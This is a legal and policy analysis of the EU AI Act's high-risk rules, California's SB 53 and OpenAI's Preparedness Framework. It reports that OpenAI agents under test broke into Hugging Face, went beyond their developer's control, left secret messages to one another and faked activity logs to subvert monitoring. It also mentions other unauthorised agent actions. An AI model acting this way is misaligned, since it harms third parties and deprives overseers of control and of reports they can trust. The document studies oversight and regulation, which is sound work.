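| Step | Summarises applications | Also ranks candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated product or safety component? | No | No |
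| Use listed in Annex III? | Yes, analysing job applications | Yes, and evaluating candidates |
| One of the four grounds? | Probably, as a preparatory task | No |
| Profiling? | Not if it only restates facts | Yes |
| Result | Exempt | High-risk |

Both versions have a listed use, so the update changes the classification only at the Article 6(3) step. Ranking applicants is more than a procedural or preparatory task, because it evaluates each applicant. Even if one of the grounds did fit, the update would not qualify for the exemption, because predicting from someone's CV how well they will suit a job is profiling.

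The European Commission classifies ranking tools as high-risk even when recruiters can override them, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The company therefore cannot keep the exemption by leaving the final choice to the recruiter. Even if it sells the summariser and the ranker as separate modules, the Commission treats them as one system when their joint output materially influences who gets an interview, and the summariser loses its exemption too. The Commission applies the same reasoning to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

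The first version is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. None of the Commission's hiring examples is a summariser. The closest exempt example is a tool that organises CV information into a searchable database, but the Commission also counts "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" as high-risk. A summary that fills in fixed fields, such as degrees and dates of employment, resembles the database. But a frontier model writing freely has to select what to include, and it may add that a candidate seems well suited. If the recruiter reads only the summaries, omitting one relevant job could keep a candidate from getting an interview. The exemption then depends on how the model handles real applications, but the company has to assess whether the product is exempt before selling it.

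### General-purpose systems with no named use

A general chatbot can rank job applicants if a recruiter pastes in their CVs. If its provider could avoid the high-risk rules just by not specifying a purpose for it, the most flexible systems would have the fewest duties.

The European Commission tries to prevent this in the draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and consider the system high-risk. This applies especially when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A chatbot whose terms prohibit screening job applicants, but whose website shows a recruiter using it to screen them, would be high-risk.

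A provider can still keep its system out of the high-risk category by clearly and consistently excluding high-risk uses. Responsibility may then pass to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could happen to an employer that sets up a chatbot to rank applicants, against the developer's terms. The Omnibus specifies what help the original provider owes such a company, including technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to meet the requirements for a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

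The same Omnibus bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered systems meant for this, as well as systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban by naming a different purpose. A similar test for hiring would cover chatbots that rank applicants on request, but it could also put nearly every chatbot in the high-risk category.

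The Commission's position on general-purpose systems is not yet final. It published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 after several delays, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the compliance company Secure Privacy said the consultation would end on 23 July and expected a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December, and the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page still refers to a draft.

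### The provider as judge of its own case

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. Before selling the system, it must write down the intended purpose, the listed use, the ground it relies on and why the system does not profile people. It does not have to send this assessment to anyone unless an authority asks for it, but it must register the system in a public EU database. Neither the provider nor the companies that use the system then have to meet any of the duties for high-risk systems.

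The European Commission defends the exemption as proportionate, since the listed uses would otherwise include many systems that hardly affect anyone. One of its examples is a tool that emails applicants to confirm that their application has arrived. Requiring a risk-management system for such a tool would add expense without protecting anyone.

The Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have gone further and stopped requiring providers to register exempted systems. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that this met resistance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, restored the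 duty. In the final text, they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

Providers now have to register less information about an exempted system. The earlier text, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, required "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption and a list of the countries where the system was on sale. The current list, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, omits both. The entry for the recruitment assistant would give its name, provider, status and purpose, and the ground claimed, "preparatory task". A rejected applicant could learn that the company had claimed an exemption, but not why it thought the assistant's summaries had no influence on the outcome.

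Bommasani and colleagues' warning about companies that classify themselves applies here. The database gives regulators a starting point, but a provider does not have to register a system if it concludes that Annex III does not list the system's use. According to the Commission, a tool that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording has no listed use, while a tool that schedules interviews has one and needs the exemption. Providers that want to avoid attention therefore have a reason to argue that Annex III does not cover their systems.

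Authorities can re-examine a classification, order the provider to comply and fine it if it misclassified the system to get around the rules. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model inside them. The recruitment assistant uses another company's model, so a national authority would supervise it.

### Deferred to 2027 and 2028

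The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The delay covers Article 6, so providers do not yet have to document an exemption under it.

The high-risk requirements will apply to systems already on sale by the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. According to the European Union, a single unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. If the software company starts selling its ranking tool in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the requirements. Replacing the frontier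 model inside the tool with a newer one would arguably be a significant change, so the company would have a reason to keep the old model.

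## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face incident

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to publish information about their models and report certain incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The reporting duty applies only if the law covers the model, the developer and the event, and the Hugging Face break-in appears not to have been a covered event.

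### Which models and developers the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many kinds of task. A chemistry model that can only design molecules therefore falls outside the law regardless of its training compute, as it does in the EU. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the definition has no rule for compute used to generate synthetic data.

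California's threshold is also more rigid than the EU's. A developer cannot rebut its classification, and no authority can bring a capable model into scope if it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek's R1, trained with roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold, is out of scope however well it performs.

A company becomes a "frontier developer", with the duties that follow, when it starts training a model on which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. But the definition counts only the company's own compute, which can leave no developer responsible for a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and a second company applies another 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The resulting model has had 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP of training and is arguably a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26 FLOP, so on a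 literal reading neither is a frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would have become a provider, because its modification used more than a third of the original compute.

The law defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty or penalty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
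|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments on release | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

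The penalty clause in the last row applies only to large frontier developers, which weakens the provisions above it. A smaller frontier developer that conceals a reportable incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build because it excludes money from investors. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a frontier model and stay in the lighter tier until the year after its sales pass $500 million. However, the revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test, so it does not cover large firms from other industries. The affiliates clause also stops a large company from escaping the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

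The Legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this might require further legislation.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53's definition of an incident depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

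A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion, and losses from separate incidents are not added together. Ten attacks that each did $200 million in damage would cost $2 billion in total, but none would reach the threshold.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, each with a joint condition.

| Kind of incident | What happens | What must also be true |
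|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | This "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results, which on the natural reading means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | This causes "death or bodily injury" |
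| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The injury condition produces odd results. A developer must report that a model escaped its control if one person breaks an arm as a result, but not if the model does $900 million in damage and injures nobody, unless the deception definition also applies. Developers also don't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until the theft injures someone, which is too late for the state to warn anyone.

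Only the deception definition allows early warning. Yet in its findings, the Legislature lists AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that led to the law. It also calls timely reporting essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and emerging risks have usually not hurt anyone yet.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of model weights if it causes property damage, even without an injury. The broader definition has little effect because it mainly helps determine which employees the chapter protects. Still, the Legislature wrote this broader definition and did not use it for the reporting duty.

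A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, but no rule requires a developer to record why an event does not qualify. In the EU, by contrast, a provider that exempts a system from the high-risk category must write down its reasons.

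The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A contract that forbade the developer to disclose incidents could therefore remove the duty to report them, even for a model the law would otherwise cover.

### Applying the definition to the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. There are no reports of injuries.

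OpenAI is a large frontier developer. It does not publish its models' training compute, so outsiders cannot check that the models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the debate has been about the event rather than the models' compute.

Without an injury, the break-in cannot count as a weights incident, whatever the agents accessed inside either company. Nor can it count as a loss-of-control incident, although it clearly fits the first half of that definition. The models' conduct matches the catastrophe definition in two ways, since they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But the harm was too small to qualify, as nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion.

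If the same agents had broken into a hospital's computers and a patient had been injured as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days, even though the models' behaviour and OpenAI's failure to contain them would have been the same. Whether a developer must report a loss of control to the state therefore depends partly on whether someone happens to be hurt.

It is harder to say whether the incident meets the law's definition of deception. Mission Local cites a report by the research nonprofit METR, which found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. The law excludes such behaviour only if it occurs within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability, and KQED wrote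 that the models "were told to hack" but "were not told to leave the building". KQED also reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion appears only in the deception definition and arguably does not fit this test.

The remaining condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents had worked together against a real company for days without their developer noticing, and a similar attack on a power grid or a hospital network could be far worse. But these agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, which is far less serious than causing 50 casualties. The law does not define how large an increase is "material", so a developer that wants to avoid reporting can conclude in good faith that the condition was not met.

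At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR's findings came out later that month, so Snow spoke before the public knew about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report on every security incident at an AI company. That is true, but it does not explain why this incident falls outside the deception definition.

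Most of what the public knows about the break-in came from voluntary disclosures. OpenAI published its own account and let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked. A mandatory report would not have given the public these details, because the law keeps incident reports confidential and the state publishes only anonymised yearly summaries. But mandatory reporting would have entitled state officials to an account within 15 days.

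OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed other cases of agents acting without authorisation. Mission Local reports that several of these, like the break-in, fell outside SB 53, including a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

### Models used only inside a company

OpenAI had not released one of the models involved in the break-in. SB 53 only partly covers such models, because a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, that is, makes it available to a third party. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and let only its own staff use it for years without having to publish a report on it.

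Large developers do have some duties for these models. Their frameworks must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The frameworks must also describe how the developers review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Smaller frontier developers have none of these duties.

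Incident reporting covers internal models as fully as released ones, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. OpenAI was only testing its models, but that did not take the break-in out of scope, except perhaps under the evaluation clause in the definition of deception. In the EU, however, a developer could argue that the AI Act does not cover a model under test.

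SB 53 does not define "internal use." Its definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate activities, so a developer could argue that testing an unfinished model is part of development and leave it out of the quarterly summary. That would be a serious omission, because tests can be among the riskiest things a developer does with a model. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models while it trains and experiments with them.

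### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the break-in

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the following month.

SB 1047 defined an AI safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of several ways. Two of these resemble the Hugging Face case: a covered model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Critical harms included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill required developers to report safety incidents even if the harm never occurred.

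| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained models | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Developer's revenue | Irrelevant | Over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Trigger for a report | A demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm | Injury, death or catastrophe, or a narrow form of deception |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
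| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |

Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in, because the models acted in a way nobody had requested and the company's controls failed. OpenAI could have argued that the event revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it, or that an attack on a software platform is weak evidence about attacks on critical infrastructure. But the 72-hour reporting period would have started once OpenAI had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so relying on either argument to stay silent would have been risky.

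Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, went further, saying the bill would have let California start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to do more to prevent loss-of-control incidents. An auditor might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, or might have missed them as OpenAI did. The reporting claim is much better supported, because it depends only on the bill's wording and the known facts.

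### Why the Legislature chose a narrower law

SB 1047's opponents thought the dangers it addressed were too speculative to legislate for. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. In his veto message, Newsom instead warned of false reassurance. After the veto, he convened the expert group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations.

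A California Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and says it relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. Senator Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law, so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. This limited what the bill could require, because the companies had mostly promised to test their models and write safety policies.

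Politics also narrowed the bill. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Anthropic gave technical assistance and Wiener held discussions with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. The final bill passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. Soon after the break-in, Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong, and that he and Governor Newsom had worked to produce a bill that Newsom would sign. Wiener had reason to compromise, since another veto would have left California with no reporting duty.

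Still, the need for a compromise does not justify every condition in it. The Office of Emergency Services has a fair concern that receiving reports on every security problem at an AI company could hide the serious ones. But few incidents involve a developer losing control of its models while they attack another company. A short confidential report on such an incident would cost a developer with more than $500 million in revenue very little, while wrongly excluding one could leave the state unaware of a dangerous model.

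The narrow trigger apparently did not surprise legislators. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret their opposition. Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

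Newsom's spokesperson defended SB 53 by saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider, among other things, whether companies can tell before training if they will be covered and whether outsiders can verify whether they are.

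The mandatory review covers the definitions of the model and the developer, but not the definitions of the event, "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face case seems to have failed at the event definitions. The Legislature can amend them at any time, but nobody is required to tell it each year whether they still work.

### The investigation and the lawsuit

In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in. Two years earlier, OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047. A coalition of 15 states also demanded an account of the breach from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

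California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September. By early October, he had subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November, he sued the company in San Francisco.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Civil Code section lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, roughly an activity that interferes with the health, safety or rights of the community at large. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay civil penalties. The title page does not cite SB 53, but that law could still play a part in the case because a court can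 treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

Neither law has a compute threshold or a revenue test, and neither requires an injury before the state can act. The state mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how that risk is managed, or a large developer's compliance with its framework. It excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaching its published framework, but whether OpenAI did so is part of a separate dispute over when OpenAI's safeguards apply.

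According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. These are one side's claims in an unfinished case. If they are accurate, the state had to investigate just to learn how many incidents there were. Under a broader reporting duty, OpenAI would have had to report each one.

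In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it took the incidents seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

Four days before the state sued, several advocacy groups sued a wider set of companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and refers to incidents including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups could not sue for penalties under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can.

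General laws can cover conduct that a scoping rule excludes, but they work slowly and after the event. A judge must decide what counts as an unfair practice or a nuisance in AI testing, and until then other developers do not know what the law requires. General laws also do not give the state regular information about incidents, which SB 53 was meant to provide.

### The New York and Illinois laws

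New York and Illinois followed California with similar laws. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* describes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act as building on SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline makes no difference for an event that falls outside the definition of an incident.

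In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315 and became the first state to require outside safety auditors. In California, a developer can decide by itself that an event was not a critical safety incident, and it does not have to tell anyone outside the company that the question arose. An auditor with access to the company's records might find such a decision and disagree with it, if the audit covers incidents the company did not report.

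California still has to decide how to run its own system. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say the state's decisions about which companies to cover and how to triage incident information will shape its handling of AI risk for years. They advise California to ensure that the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents."

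Triage, or sorting reports by urgency, works only on incidents reported to the state. The Office of Emergency Services could invite developers to report near misses voluntarily, and SB 53 already encourages them to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold. But a developer that fears a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, and California has now sued OpenAI over one. To make such reports mandatory, the Legislature would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident. Congress could first pass one of the federal bills on frontier AI and override the state's rules.

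## OpenAI's disputes over when its own safeguards apply

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, but the developer writes that framework and decides in it which models are covered and when safeguards apply. Between April 2025 and September 2026, critics challenged OpenAI four times over such rules. Each time, OpenAI's reading gave the company fewer duties than the critics' reading would have.

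### The Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

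| Tracked category | High threshold | Safeguards at High | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Security controls; misuse safeguards for release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
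| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

Security controls protect a model from theft. Misuse safeguards, such as refusals and account monitoring, deal with malicious users. Misalignment safeguards deal with a model that does harm on its own, against its developer's intentions. They include monitoring an agent's actions and running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach.

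If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. As of April 2025, it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework therefore applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. A whole risk category must meet all five criteria, so a severe risk can be excluded simply because nobody yet knows how to measure it.

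OpenAI's revision changed two categories from the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It removed persuasion, which OpenAI decided did not fit the criteria and now handles through other policies. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as dropping mass manipulation from the critical risks. The revision also split up "model autonomy", which previously had four defined risk levels. One of the resulting parts is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI made this a "research category", which has no thresholds, because its understanding of the threat was not mature enough.

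OpenAI also decides how the framework applies. The company's leadership appoints the members of its internal Safety Advisory Group, which settles doubts about whether the framework covers a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board of directors can reverse. OpenAI may also reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

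### April 2025: "not a frontier model"

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. OpenAI did not publish a system card, the safety report that usually comes with a new model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card.

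The second version of the Preparedness Framework is dated the following day, and the first models released under it were OpenAI's next reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The beta version was therefore still in force for GPT-4.1. It committed OpenAI to testing its models as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change". One trigger for testing was a more than twofold increase in effective compute, which is roughly training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The commitment made no exception for models behind the frontier. A clear gain in programming looks like a non-trivial change, so OpenAI probably had a duty to test GPT-4.1.

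OpenAI's beta framework mentions system cards as something the company already produced, but does not commit it to publishing one for every model. OpenAI departed from its usual practice when it withheld a card, but it did not clearly break the framework. Without the card, outsiders could not tell whether the company had run the tests.

The second version's rule on scope covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. OpenAI lists every frontier model it plans to release as one example, naming o1 and o3, but does not define "frontier model". Because this is only an example, a model that OpenAI considers behind the frontier can still be in scope if it might reach a threshold.

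GPT-4.1 probably could not have reached High. OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini, which it released the same month, were below High in all three categories, and it regarded GPT-4.1 as less advanced. Excluding GPT-4.1 was therefore probably correct, but the label is weak evidence for that. The second version also covers minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and a developer can find an unexpected increase only by testing models it believes to be unremarkable.

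OpenAI later also argued that the model introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as speech) or ways of interacting with it, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, published in May. Neither version of the framework makes coverage depend on such changes, and a model can become better at finding software flaws while still only reading and writing text.

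Google had made a similar distinction that spring, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" and did not publish a model card until about three weeks later.

### February 2026: High capability "in conjunction with" autonomy

GPT-5.3-Codex, an agentic coding model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Under the framework's table, that level calls for misalignment safeguards when OpenAI deploys a model internally on a large scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, described monitoring of all staff use of Codex through the company's standard tools. But the monitoring examined the model's actions only after they happened, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

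OpenAI maintained that it did not need such a report. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

The phrase does appear in the framework's table, but in the column on risk rather than the one on safeguards. The risk column describes how a model skilled at hacking could endanger OpenAI itself. In conjunction with long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass sandboxes and monitoring might compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column lists misalignment protections for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy.

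Two other parts of the framework count against OpenAI's reading, although the reading is logical. If the safeguards exist to prevent a harm that only an autonomous model can cause, other models do not need them.

In its appendix on misalignment safeguards, OpenAI lists the claims it could use to show that it has met the requirement. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the suggested evidence is an evaluation showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. A lack of autonomy is therefore a way to meet the requirement. If it exempted the model from the requirement, OpenAI would have had little reason to list it.

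The other is the entry for long-range autonomy among the research categories. OpenAI lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response to that capability for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category. That would already cover an autonomous model with High cybersecurity capability, so on OpenAI's reading, the separate requirement in the cybersecurity row adds almost nothing.

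The two readings differ most when nobody knows how autonomous a model is.

| Long-range autonomy of a model that is High in cybersecurity | If High alone triggers the safeguards | If autonomy is also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Required | Required |
| Ruled out by good tests | Required, but the tests can help satisfy them | Not required |
| Uncertain | Required | Not required, as OpenAI applied the rule |

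GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the last row. OpenAI wrote that it had neither robust evaluations nor a threshold for long-range autonomy, and that it "had to lean on proxy evaluations" such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs through a command line. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on such proxies and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

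The results in the system card do not establish that the model could run a severe cyberattack alone, but they hardly rule it out. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI itself saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed it making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work. However, it failed the hardest tests of evading defences, and it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints that the security company Irregular gave it.

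OpenAI applied different standards to the two parts of its joint condition. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but assumed the model lacked autonomy because it had no evidence that it had any. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have applied under either reading.

In 2023 OpenAI had deliberately avoided this kind of trigger. Autonomy was then a separate tracked category, and the beta's commitments applied when any one category became more severe, "rather than only when they all increase together". OpenAI said this would "err on the side of safety". After the revision, OpenAI interpreted the safeguards as depending on a capability for which it no longer had defined levels.

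The Midas Project argued that High cybersecurity capability was enough to trigger the safeguards, and that OpenAI had broken a commitment that SB 53 made binding by releasing the model without them. It added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group said that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

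*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 analysis that predates the dispute, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This suggests that the plain reading came naturally to someone with no stake in the case. The Midas Project has the better textual argument, but it is less certain that a court would find a breach, because a judge might give weight to what OpenAI says it intended. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

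### July 2026: whether the models that escaped were Critical

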